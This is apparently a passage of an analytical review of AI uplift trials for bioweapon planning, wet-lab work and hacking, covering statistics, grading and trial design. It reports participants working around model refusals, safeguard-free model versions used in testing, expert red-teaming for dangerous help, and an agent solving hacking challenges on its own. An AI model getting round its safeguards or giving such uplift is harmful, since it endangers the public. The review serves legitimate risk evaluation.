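OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. The GPT-4 users received training in how to prompt the model and what mistakes to expect from it. OpenAI would disqualify anyone in the internet-only half who used AI, including the AI answers in a search engine. The biologists worked at a secure site without their phones while a supervisor watched their screens.

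Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody could combine the answers into one working plan. Participants did the tasks in random order in a single session of up to five hours. Half finished within about three hours, and two ran out of time.

A virologist from Gryphon then graded each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. The virologist didn't know who had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI also checked them with a model.

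| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant by OpenAI's test, though the choice of test is disputed. GPT-4 didn't save time or make the tasks feel easier, and innovation scores were low in every group. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift".

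The larger gain for experts in the table could come from their expertise, from the missing safeguards in their version of GPT-4, or from chance. OpenAI gave the experts a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The students are also a doubtful stand-in for novices, because they were older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

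OpenAI let participants who had access to GPT-4 choose how much to use it, as a real attacker would. Some never used it, and others used nothing else. The trial therefore measured the effect of having access to the model, which may be smaller than the effect of using it well.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has since published more trials of this kind than any other developer. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. The comparison probably covered only the companies' newer models, since it left out OpenAI's GPT-4 study.

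In the trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The uplift usually quoted for this trial is 2.53×, which is consistent with the rounded averages of 63% and 25%. The second decimal place suggests more precision than the trial had. Anthropic's margin of error on the Opus 4 average is by itself wide enough to allow any ratio from about 2 to 3, and the control group's average is uncertain too.

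Anthropic reports that the Claude groups' plans also had substantially fewer critical failures (errors that would ruin the whole attempt). The company presents the result as an update to RAND's null finding and points to the improvement in models since 2023. Better models probably explain part of the difference, since people in the same trial who used the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than those who used Opus 4. But Anthropic also removed the safeguards that had hampered RAND's teams and used a different rubric, so better models may not explain all of it.

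Later in 2025, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates for its trial of Claude Opus 4.5. Ten with the model and eleven without it wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. This was the trial in which scores roughly doubled.

Anthropic repeated the task in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, with a rubric worth 96 points and a list of 18 possible critical failures. None of the biologists had experience in weapons or defense. Each biologist had 16 hours to work, spread over three days in the new groups and four days in the Opus 4.5 groups.

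| Group | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The six biologists who had only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Oddly, people did worse with the newer of the two Opus models. The figure of 5.6 has also appeared as the average for Opus 4.6, which may be a mix-up. Anthropic warns that the different schedules may explain some of the differences. Chance could explain some too, because one unusually weak protocol among ten can shift the average by half a failure.

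Mythos Preview raised the average result above that of Opus 4.6, but the best protocol written with each model had two critical failures. A developer worried about one capable attacker may learn more from the best protocol than from the average, although the quality of the best of ten or twelve protocols depends largely on luck.

Anthropic ran a second exercise for the same model, which it calls an "uplift trial". Ten biologists with doctorates had Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours to write a plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Anthropic describes no control group. It asked outside experts to judge how much the model had contributed to each plan and whether the plan was likely to succeed. A single plan that did well on both criteria, and stood out from those written with earlier models, would have been a sign of notable ability. The experts found no such plan. They also noticed that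 the model sometimes elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning them.

This result is useful because it shows that ten trained people failed to write a convincing plan with the model's help, but it doesn't measure uplift because the trial had no control group.

In June 2026, Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Claude Mythos 5 with five teams of three. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had at least one critical gap. All five teams chose the same broad class of agent. If the model steered them to it, the five plans are closer to one plan tested five times, and the exercise gives little evidence of what the model could do with another idea. The chemistry trial in the same system card did have a control group, but it was so small that a single strong or weak chemist could change the result.

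### Why twice the score isn't twice the danger

A rubric usually adds up points for each correct element of a plan, so a plan with a fatal error can still score well. In the Opus 4.5 trial, the biologists with access to the model earned about two-thirds of the available points, but their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures.

Counting critical failures, as Anthropic now does, brings the score closer to what matters. But the count doesn't rise and fall in proportion to the chance of success either. Suppose that a biologist avoids each of the 18 critical failures with the same probability q, and that avoiding one makes it no more or less likely that they avoid another. Then:

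- average number of critical failures = 18(1 − q)
- chance of a protocol with none = q¹⁸

| Average critical failures | Chance of avoiding each one | Chance of a protocol with none |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6 group) | 63% | 0.03% |
| 4.3 (Mythos Preview group) | 76% | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (Anthropic's mark for notable ability) | 90% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 40% |

Between the first two rows, the average number of errors falls by about a third, while the chance of a flawless protocol rises 27-fold but stays below 1%. A further drop in the average, from 4.3 to 1.8, would add 14 percentage points to that chance. Errors could therefore appear to decline steadily from one model to the next while the number of protocols without a known fatal error rises suddenly.

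The third row also suggests that Anthropic's threshold of 1.8 failures would give a late warning. On these assumptions, if twelve people averaged exactly 1.8 failures, about two of them would already have written a protocol with no failures.

Participants' errors are unlikely to be independent. If everyone fails the same four steps, the average number of errors is about four and the chance of a flawless protocol is zero. If a few weak participants make most of the errors, flawless protocols are more common than the table shows. Nearly everyone in the Mythos Preview group had at least four critical failures, which fits the first pattern a little better, but twelve people are too few to tell which pattern is right. Developers could help by publishing how many participants made each error, without naming the errors.

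These trials also grade only one attempt at a written protocol. An attacker whose first try failed could look for the mistake and try again with the model's help. A count of errors in a first draft doesn't show how many of them the attacker would find. This matters most for errors that show up quickly and at little expense, and much less for those that waste months of work.

OpenAI handled fatal errors differently. If someone missed a preliminary step, the graders gave no accuracy points for the more advanced steps that depended on it. That rule stops a hopeless plan from collecting points for its later sections. But a small early omission can also wipe out the score of an otherwise good answer, so scores depend more on luck, and a near miss can look the same as a very poor answer. Similarly, nine of ten novices scored zero in Reflection AI's trial of Beam, so readers can't tell how close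 those failed plans came to working.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, a level it considered concerning. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not significant. Counts like this are easier to interpret than averages because they relate to a level of performance that experts can describe. But they discard information, since a rise from 3 to 7 doesn't change the count.

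### What graders can and can't judge

Two experts may read the same plan and disagree about whether it would work. If graders disagree at random, they don't make AI look better or worse on average, but they make a real difference harder to detect. Statisticians measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the plans. If one grader's reliability is r, the average of k independent graders has a reliability of:

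- kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If one grader scores each plan with a reliability of r = 0.5, a trial needs twice as many participants as it would with perfect grading. Using four graders per plan raises the reliability to 0.8, and the trial needs 1.25 times as many. Hiring three more graders is usually easier than recruiting and supervising ten more biologists.

The formula works only if the graders score separately. OpenAI's second expert confirmed scores that the first had already given, and people who see a number tend to stay near it. Confirming scores can catch slips, but it doesn't show how much two experts would have disagreed if they had scored separately.

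Grader bias is more serious than random disagreement between graders because adding participants doesn't reduce it. Even graders who aren't told which plans involved AI may recognize its style and favor it. Answers from people with GPT-4 tended to be longer and to include more relevant details. OpenAI points out that people who search the internet don't always write down every detail they find, even when they think it important, whereas a model writes out everything. Some of the gain in completeness may therefore come from better note-taking. If graders gave well-organized answers an extra quarter of a point, that would produce the whole accuracy gain among the students.

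Researchers can check whether the blinding worked by asking graders to guess which plans involved AI. If their guesses are no better than chance, it probably did.

Even graders who agree and have no bias can be wrong about whether a plan would work. Nobody is allowed to test a plan for a weapon, so graders can't check their judgments against a result. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5 card that it "cannot empirically validate the biological designs" from its tests. Experts may overlook a flaw that would appear only in practice, or mark down an unfamiliar method that would have worked. Anthropic found that the scoring in one of its automated tests, in which models design DNA fragments, could likewise pass designs that wouldn't function and reject valid approaches. The company plans to drop that test.

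A protocol for a known virus is easier to grade than a plan for a new weapon, because graders can compare it with a published method. But Anthropic writes that a large gap remains between writing a protocol that earns a perfect score and carrying it out, which is difficult even for experts.

Researchers could partly check the graders by having people write protocols for a harmless organism, grading them with the same kind of rubric, and paying skilled technicians to follow each one exactly. The published trials haven't done this. It would show how often a protocol with a given score works, and whether the errors that graders call fatal actually make a protocol fail. The results might not fully apply to dangerous agents, but they would be better than having no check on the graders.

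### When expert opinion replaces the trial

Trials with people are expensive, and each trial on a dangerous subject exposes another group of people to hazardous information. OpenAI gives this exposure to information about biological threats as one reason for stopping at 100 participants. A company that releases a model every month or two would have to expose new people each time, because people who have already done the task can't do it afresh.

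Developers have partly replaced trials with expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change its assessment. Its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports expert ratings and a team exercise, but no comparison with people who lacked the model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as only modestly more capable than Mythos 5, so the omission is defensible for this one release. After several such releases, though, the most recent controlled trial would have tested a much weaker model than the current one.

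Experts who red-teamed Mythos Preview reported that it preferred complicated designs to simple ones that were more likely to work, and that it stated guesses as confidently as established facts. Such findings, which a score can't provide, help explain why plans fail and which improvements in the model would be worrying.

Expert opinion is a much weaker measure of uplift than a trial, partly because experts may misjudge the model's advice on subjects they know less well. Several of the Mythos Preview experts found the model most helpful on the subjects users knew least about. One cautioned that this might be partly an illusion, because people have trouble recognizing errors outside their own field.

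Experts also disagree widely. The three chemists scored Mythos 5.1's uplift at 3, 3 and 0. The median of 3 doesn't reflect the disagreement, and none of them gave the mean score of 2. Anthropic had said in April that it would treat top scores from at least a third of the experts, and at least three of them, as a sign that a model might be near its higher threshold. In a panel of three chemists, all of them would have to give the top score.

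The experts who rate a scenario's feasibility have often helped create it. In the Mythos Preview tests, specialists rated the scenarios they had developed with the model as largely feasible, while outside graders found critical gaps in every plan from the biologists without weapons expertise. Anthropic takes this contrast as evidence that the model multiplies the abilities people already have. That may well be right, but different people graded the two sets of plans, and people tend to rate their own work more generously. Having the same outside graders rate both sets would show how much of the difference came from who did the grading.

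Anthropic's team exercises fall between red-teaming and a trial. In the crop-protection exercise for Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, with estimates ranging from 40 to 95. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, specialists did slightly better. With only five or six teams, the ranking can easily change from one exercise to the next.

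The latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had a similar assessment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from two team exercises with the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

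Estimates of time saved aren't comparable across tasks, so the drop from 72.5 days with Mythos 5 to 15 with Mythos 5.2 doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 was far less helpful. The estimates also depend on the judgment of people who never saw anyone do the work unaided. For a harmless problem like protecting a crop, Anthropic could observe unaided work by giving a few teams the same 16 hours without the model. Even if no team finished, graders could compare how far they got.

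Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below Anthropic's higher threshold, but wants to know what score would have put it above. He also doubts that exercises like these would give advance warning of a model that overcomes its predecessors' weaknesses. The calculation with 18 critical failures gives his doubt some support, since the chance of a flawless plan can stay close to zero through several improvements and then rise quickly.

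## Trials in a working laboratory

A correct written protocol can still fail if the person following it contaminates the cells or misreads a machine. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. If a lack of tacit knowledge stops most would-be attackers, a chatbot may help them much less than written-plan trials suggest. To find out, researchers have to watch people do physical work on harmless materials, with and without AI.

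Governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling the material that goes into them. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, point out that this doesn't work for biological weapons, because living materials are abundant and much of the equipment is common, which leaves hands-on skill as one of the main barriers. They use the term "real uplift" for help that enables an untrained person to carry out a complex task competently, as opposed to describing how to do it.

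*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, gives examples of what a novice has to know at the bench: which tube to pick up, which setting to use, and what to do when the expected result doesn't appear.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center. Over three days, ten employees each had to put a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a particular protein. None had experience with this kind of laboratory work. Five of them, chosen at random, had ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Anyone who failed could try once more.

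| Result | Internet only (5 people) | With ChatGPT o1 (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Finished, and a test detected the protein | 2 | 3 |

Even the gap on the first attempt could easily be luck. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten would have finished anyway, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about one time in four. The researchers say the pilot was too small for a statistically significant result.

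Staff also helped participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to write another prompt. This let the researchers observe more people reaching the later steps, but it makes it hard to say what either group could have done without that help.

The pilot was more informative about how AI advice goes wrong. Volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. They also found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to text. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the button problem, although people complained that its long answers slowed them down. An expert grading a written protocol at a desk could easily miss an error like the one about the button.

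Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that a laboratory task be safe, resemble something an attacker would need to do, and have results that don't depend on an observer's opinion. It should also come in separate parts, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next. It should be hard enough that almost nobody in the control group succeeds, because otherwise AI has little room to help. Their own task was too easy by this standard, since three of the five people without AI finished it. A task can also be too hard to show uplift, as in Active Site's much larger trial, where almost nobody finished even with AI.

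They also argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance at all, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail how AI changes the mistakes people make. Close observation did reveal the red-button problem, which a count of successes would have missed. But differences between people are a reason to randomize large groups, and watching ten people can't show whether AI raised their chance of success. For studies of a highly dedicated attacker, the researchers suggest at least 100 people with AI, to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time, but a group of 100 would still have a 37% chance of containing none.

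### Active Site's trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 novices to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models at the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk.

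For the trial's three core tasks, participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and produce a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. The other two tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA.

For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to find a protocol, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They received safety training but no training in laboratory technique. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

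The researchers registered their main outcome publicly before the trial began, and their detailed analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. Registration makes it harder to try many outcomes and report only the most striking one. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups, and the staff who tested the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. These precautions matter more because one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

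After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success because they had given participants too little material to reach the original target reliably. They still didn't know who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new target to favor either group.

### What the novices achieved

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had assumed when they decided how many to recruit.

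| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

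The best evidence that AI helped comes from growing cells. If AI had no effect, a gap that large in its favor would arise by chance about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% cutoff. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger, 80% with AI against 63% without, and met the cutoff. This comparison is less reliable because people who were struggling may have been more likely to stop coming, but the two groups lost almost the same number of people, 13 with AI and 12 without.

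The people with AI also grew their cells about six days sooner on average, if those who never succeeded count as finishing on the last day. They typically needed three attempts instead of four. More than half of the control group learned the task too, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult without a mentor because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

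To measure partial progress, the researchers divided every task except the warm-up into steps, 22 in all. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on every step except the last one in assembling DNA. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can persist through a whole task. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into success, or might stay stuck at the same step.

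Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one model, which assumes that AI's effects on them are related and allows for differences in participants' ability. The model estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Its estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, well above the observed 0.79, because it draws on the other results, most of which favored the AI group.

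The pooled estimate uses more of the data than the main result, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the outcome, so it is weaker evidence than a registered test. The two results are easy to confuse because their ranges happen to have the same upper limit, 2.62.

An uplift of 1.42 for one task can also mean a larger uplift for a whole project. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would make finishing all three about 2.9 times as likely. The uplift for a long chain of tasks can therefore exceed the limit on the uplift for a typical task.

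Success was concentrated in a few people. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus. If success at producing a virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about two people in each group would have completed all three core tasks, but five did in one group and four in the other. Ability seems to have mattered too, since each additional standard deviation on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with nearly double the odds of growing cells. A capable attacker may resemble the nine people who completed all three tasks more than the average participant, but nine people are too few to show how much AI helps someone like that.

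### Where people with AI went wrong

Before assembling DNA in the laboratory, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and decide how to join them. They could do this entirely on a computer, and a language model should be useful for this kind of problem.

By the original count, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials for the task, and 56 of those requests included the correct ones. Only 12 people went on to produce the right DNA. This suggests that most people knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

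Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, checked this in November 2026 by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. So the team recounted based on what each participant used in their last attempt.

| What happened to the 77 people with AI | People |
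|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 31 ended with a plan that could not have worked regardless of their skill. Only 29 people had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. On the original count, the success rate at the bench would have been 12 out of 56 (21%).

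The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose the right materials may also have been better at laboratory work. But it allows a rough estimate of how much the bad plans lowered the AI group's success rate. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have produced the right DNA, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group. At the other extreme, if everyone with a bad plan would have failed in the laboratory even with a workable one, the AI group's rate would have stayed at 16%.

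These counts cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether AI misled people more often than the internet did. According to Hong and colleagues, people with AI made their first request for materials sooner than the control group but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. That comparison used the original, more lenient count.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several serious mistakes that the 2025 models made. The newer models also handle poorly written prompts much better. The team concludes that a new trial could find more uplift. These findings are good evidence that the advice has improved, but novices would still have to follow it in a laboratory.

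Recent models still have trouble with complete plans. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tests whether models can design this kind of DNA assembly from start to finish. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that asked for a full protocol. Even with ten attempts at each task, it never solved 14 of the 50. The models skipped checks that an experienced biologist would make routinely, though they rarely lacked basic knowledge.

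The two findings are compatible. Active Site gave participants a small set of DNA pieces to choose from and simplified the task in other ways, so a model could be good at that choice and still fail to design a whole experiment. Repeated attempts help only someone who can tell which answer is right. A novice may not see the error in a plan, but a laboratory test can show that the resulting DNA is wrong. Active Site's participants could get DNA sequencing results within a day. An attacker with similar access could use a model that is often wrong, as long as each failed attempt was quick and inexpensive.

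### Why AI made so little difference

The trial's disappointing result for AI has at least four possible explanations. The novices may have lacked hands-on skill, they may have asked poor questions, the 2025 models may have given poor advice, or the tasks may have been too hard for either group to finish in eight weeks.

A lack of hands-on skill explains part of the result. Seventeen people with AI failed to assemble the DNA even though they had a workable plan. Both groups' preference for YouTube over any single AI model also suggests this, since a technique may be easier to copy from a video than from text. That comparison is slightly unfair to AI because participants could divide their time among several models, and those with AI used it more overall than they used any one website.

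It is less clear how long such a barrier would hold up a determined person. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn:

| Skill | Their estimate of the time needed to learn it |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes | Days with supervision, weeks without |
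| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that a lack of expert judgment holds novices back, but they say the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, which many people have. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. About 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

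These examples show that basic skills are common, but most of the graduates and competitors probably had teachers, so the examples are weaker evidence about someone who has to learn alone and in secret. Active Site's trial tests that case better, because its participants had no teacher. Within 156 hours, about four full working weeks, most of the control group learned to measure small volumes and grow cells, which supports Jia and colleagues' view of basic technique. But few participants assembled the DNA or produced the virus, so learning individual techniques was not enough for most novices to complete the project.

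Some tacit knowledge may also be easier for AI to convey than the term suggests. Jia and colleagues distinguish muscle memory, which is hard to pass on in words, from expert judgment that someone could write down but usually doesn't. A model may be able to supply that judgment, but so far models seem weak at this. *BenchBench-Protocol* (August 2026) found that models did relatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence but worse when a task required an expert's sense of which approach was most likely to work.

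People with access to laboratory automation need less manual skill for some steps. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which a language model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly in all three experiments. The model's first instructions contained errors, which it corrected after seeing the error messages. This covers one routine step and requires a robot, so it doesn't remove the skill barrier for a whole project.

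Based on the reanalysis, poor advice is a strong explanation for the failures at assembling DNA, but the reanalysis covers only one of the three core tasks. Poor advice is also hard to separate from poor questions, because a model may give a wrong answer when the user leaves out a crucial fact. A better model might infer the missing fact or reply with a question about it. Newer models work better with bad prompts, which could raise uplift even if users never learn to write better ones.

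Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, suggests in a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that the trial could understate what a practiced user could do with the same models. Other developers may also need months to build useful tools on top of a new model. Righetti presents this as a hypothesis and still thinks the result shows less risk from mid-2025 AI than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

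The difficulty of the tasks limited what the trial could detect. When only about 6% of people finish, one or two lucky participants can reverse the result. Time was also short for some tasks. Participants couldn't start measuring RNA until session 23 of 39, which may partly explain the low success rate on that task. Difficulty can explain why the main result is so uncertain, but not why people with AI used the wrong pieces of DNA.

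However, the trial was easier than a real project. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one process. The virus they made is also generally simpler to produce than influenza. The 5% and 7% success rates are therefore not estimates of how many novices could make a dangerous virus.

A future trial could test these explanations by adding groups. One group could receive a correct written protocol for the same harmless tasks. If most of its members still failed, the main obstacle would be hands-on skill or lack of time. If they did much better than people with AI, the main obstacle would be the models' advice or the participants' prompts. Another group could have the same models plus a coach who is skilled at prompting but knows no biology, which would show how much the quality of the prompts matters.

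### Newer models and trained scientists

The published laboratory trials all appear to predate the models of 2026. They also leave out experts, so there is only indirect evidence about professionals. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. This fits the idea that physical work is harder for AI to improve. But professional scientists already have the basic skills a novice would need to learn, so AI could help a novice at the bench more, even if it helps professionals little.

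Righetti expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, partly because research on dangerous subjects needs closer oversight. Success is also harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, where staff can test a sample against a known standard. He wants researchers to start trying out designs now, before anyone urgently needs the results.

Active Site plans to repeat its trial as models improve, and thinks the method could be extended to other people, such as PhD students, and other skills, such as making chemicals. The 2025 results provide a baseline for what novices can do with only the internet. But Rodriguez and colleagues have since published the correct choice of DNA pieces, so participants could look it up and new models could learn it in training. A repeat of that task would need a new set of pieces, and a new control group in case the new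 set is easier or harder.

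## Trials and surveys of hacking and software work

Hacking and programming happen entirely on a computer, so researchers can test whether an attempt works instead of relying on graders to guess whether a plan would. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a common test of hacking skill, participants break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", which a computer can check immediately. But an AI system can also do a computer task by itself, which may make it hard to tell what the person contributed.

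### Hacking with a chatbot

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial that Meta ran with its model Llama 3 405B. The 62 volunteers were Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half had technical jobs but no security expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama's help.

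The novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with Llama and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

Everyone worked without Llama first, so practice could have made the model look more helpful than it was. A benefit could also have been hidden, because some volunteers ran short of time in the second hour due to meetings, and some let the model finish long answers so that observers would have the full text. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested a 2024 chatbot that could only give advice.

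The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later commissioned a larger, randomized trial from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they attempted three "attack chains", each covering an operation from start to finish. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

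Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. If novices made up half the sample, the margin of error on their 18-point gain would be about 20 points either way. The difference between the two groups' gains is even less certain, so the trial gives only weak evidence that novices gain more.

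AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people some basic skills and a reason to keep going, rather than helping equally at every step. This kind of help could lead more people to attempt attacks, but a trial can't measure that effect because it recruits all its participants in advance.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were also not statistically significant. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, the novices who finished with AI were less able on average than those who finished without it, and the 2.2 figure may understate how much AI sped them up.

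The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the people with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. An attacker using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

### When an agent does the whole task

An AI agent is a model set up to act on its own, for example by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to try next. After the trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person intervened only when processes stopped responding. In the trial, people using 2025 chatbots had eight hours and almost never solved the harder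 challenges.

The agent used a newer model than those chatbots and could also act, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two advantages. One model also used progress that a different model had left on the target system, so not every solution started from scratch. Even so, the results of the human trial were out of date within a month of publication.

A university competition suggests that letting the model act makes a large difference. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 of the 95 participants in a 24-hour event with 17 new challenges. Participants could ask an AI assistant for help, and the researchers read the resulting 2,299 messages. They also ran four kinds of agent on the same challenges, each with three Claude models. The best of the twelve combinations scored 4,900 of 7,700 points,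 enough for second place, and cost about $96.

Participants complained of flawed reasoning, invented details and code that didn't work, and they came to expect less of AI. Tang and colleagues attribute much of this to vague prompts and missing context, since the agents didn't have the same problems. Participants could choose among many models, so some may simply have used a weaker one. The study has no group without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift, but it suggests that a trial of people with a chat assistant can greatly understate what they could achieve by handing the task to an agent.

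Handing over the task changes what an uplift figure means. If an agent succeeds by itself with probability A, anyone who can start it succeeds with about the same probability, whatever their skill. Their uplift is then A − p₀, where p₀ is their chance of success without AI. Suppose A is 90%:

| Person | Success without AI | Success after handing over | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
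| Novice | 2% | 90% | 88 points | 45 |
| Technical user | 15% | 90% | 75 points | 6 |
| Expert | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 1.5 |

The uplift differs between these people only because their unaided chances differ, and those chances don't depend on the model. Once researchers know how often people succeed without AI, they need only test each new agent on the same tasks. A benchmark score is therefore a much better guide to uplift here than in biology, where someone still has to carry out the model's advice by hand.

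A trial with people can still show whether novices manage to install the agent, whether they think to give it the whole job, and whether experts improve on what the agent does alone. Some challenges in the university competition were hard for agents but manageable for people, so an agent may do better when a person steps in at the right moment.

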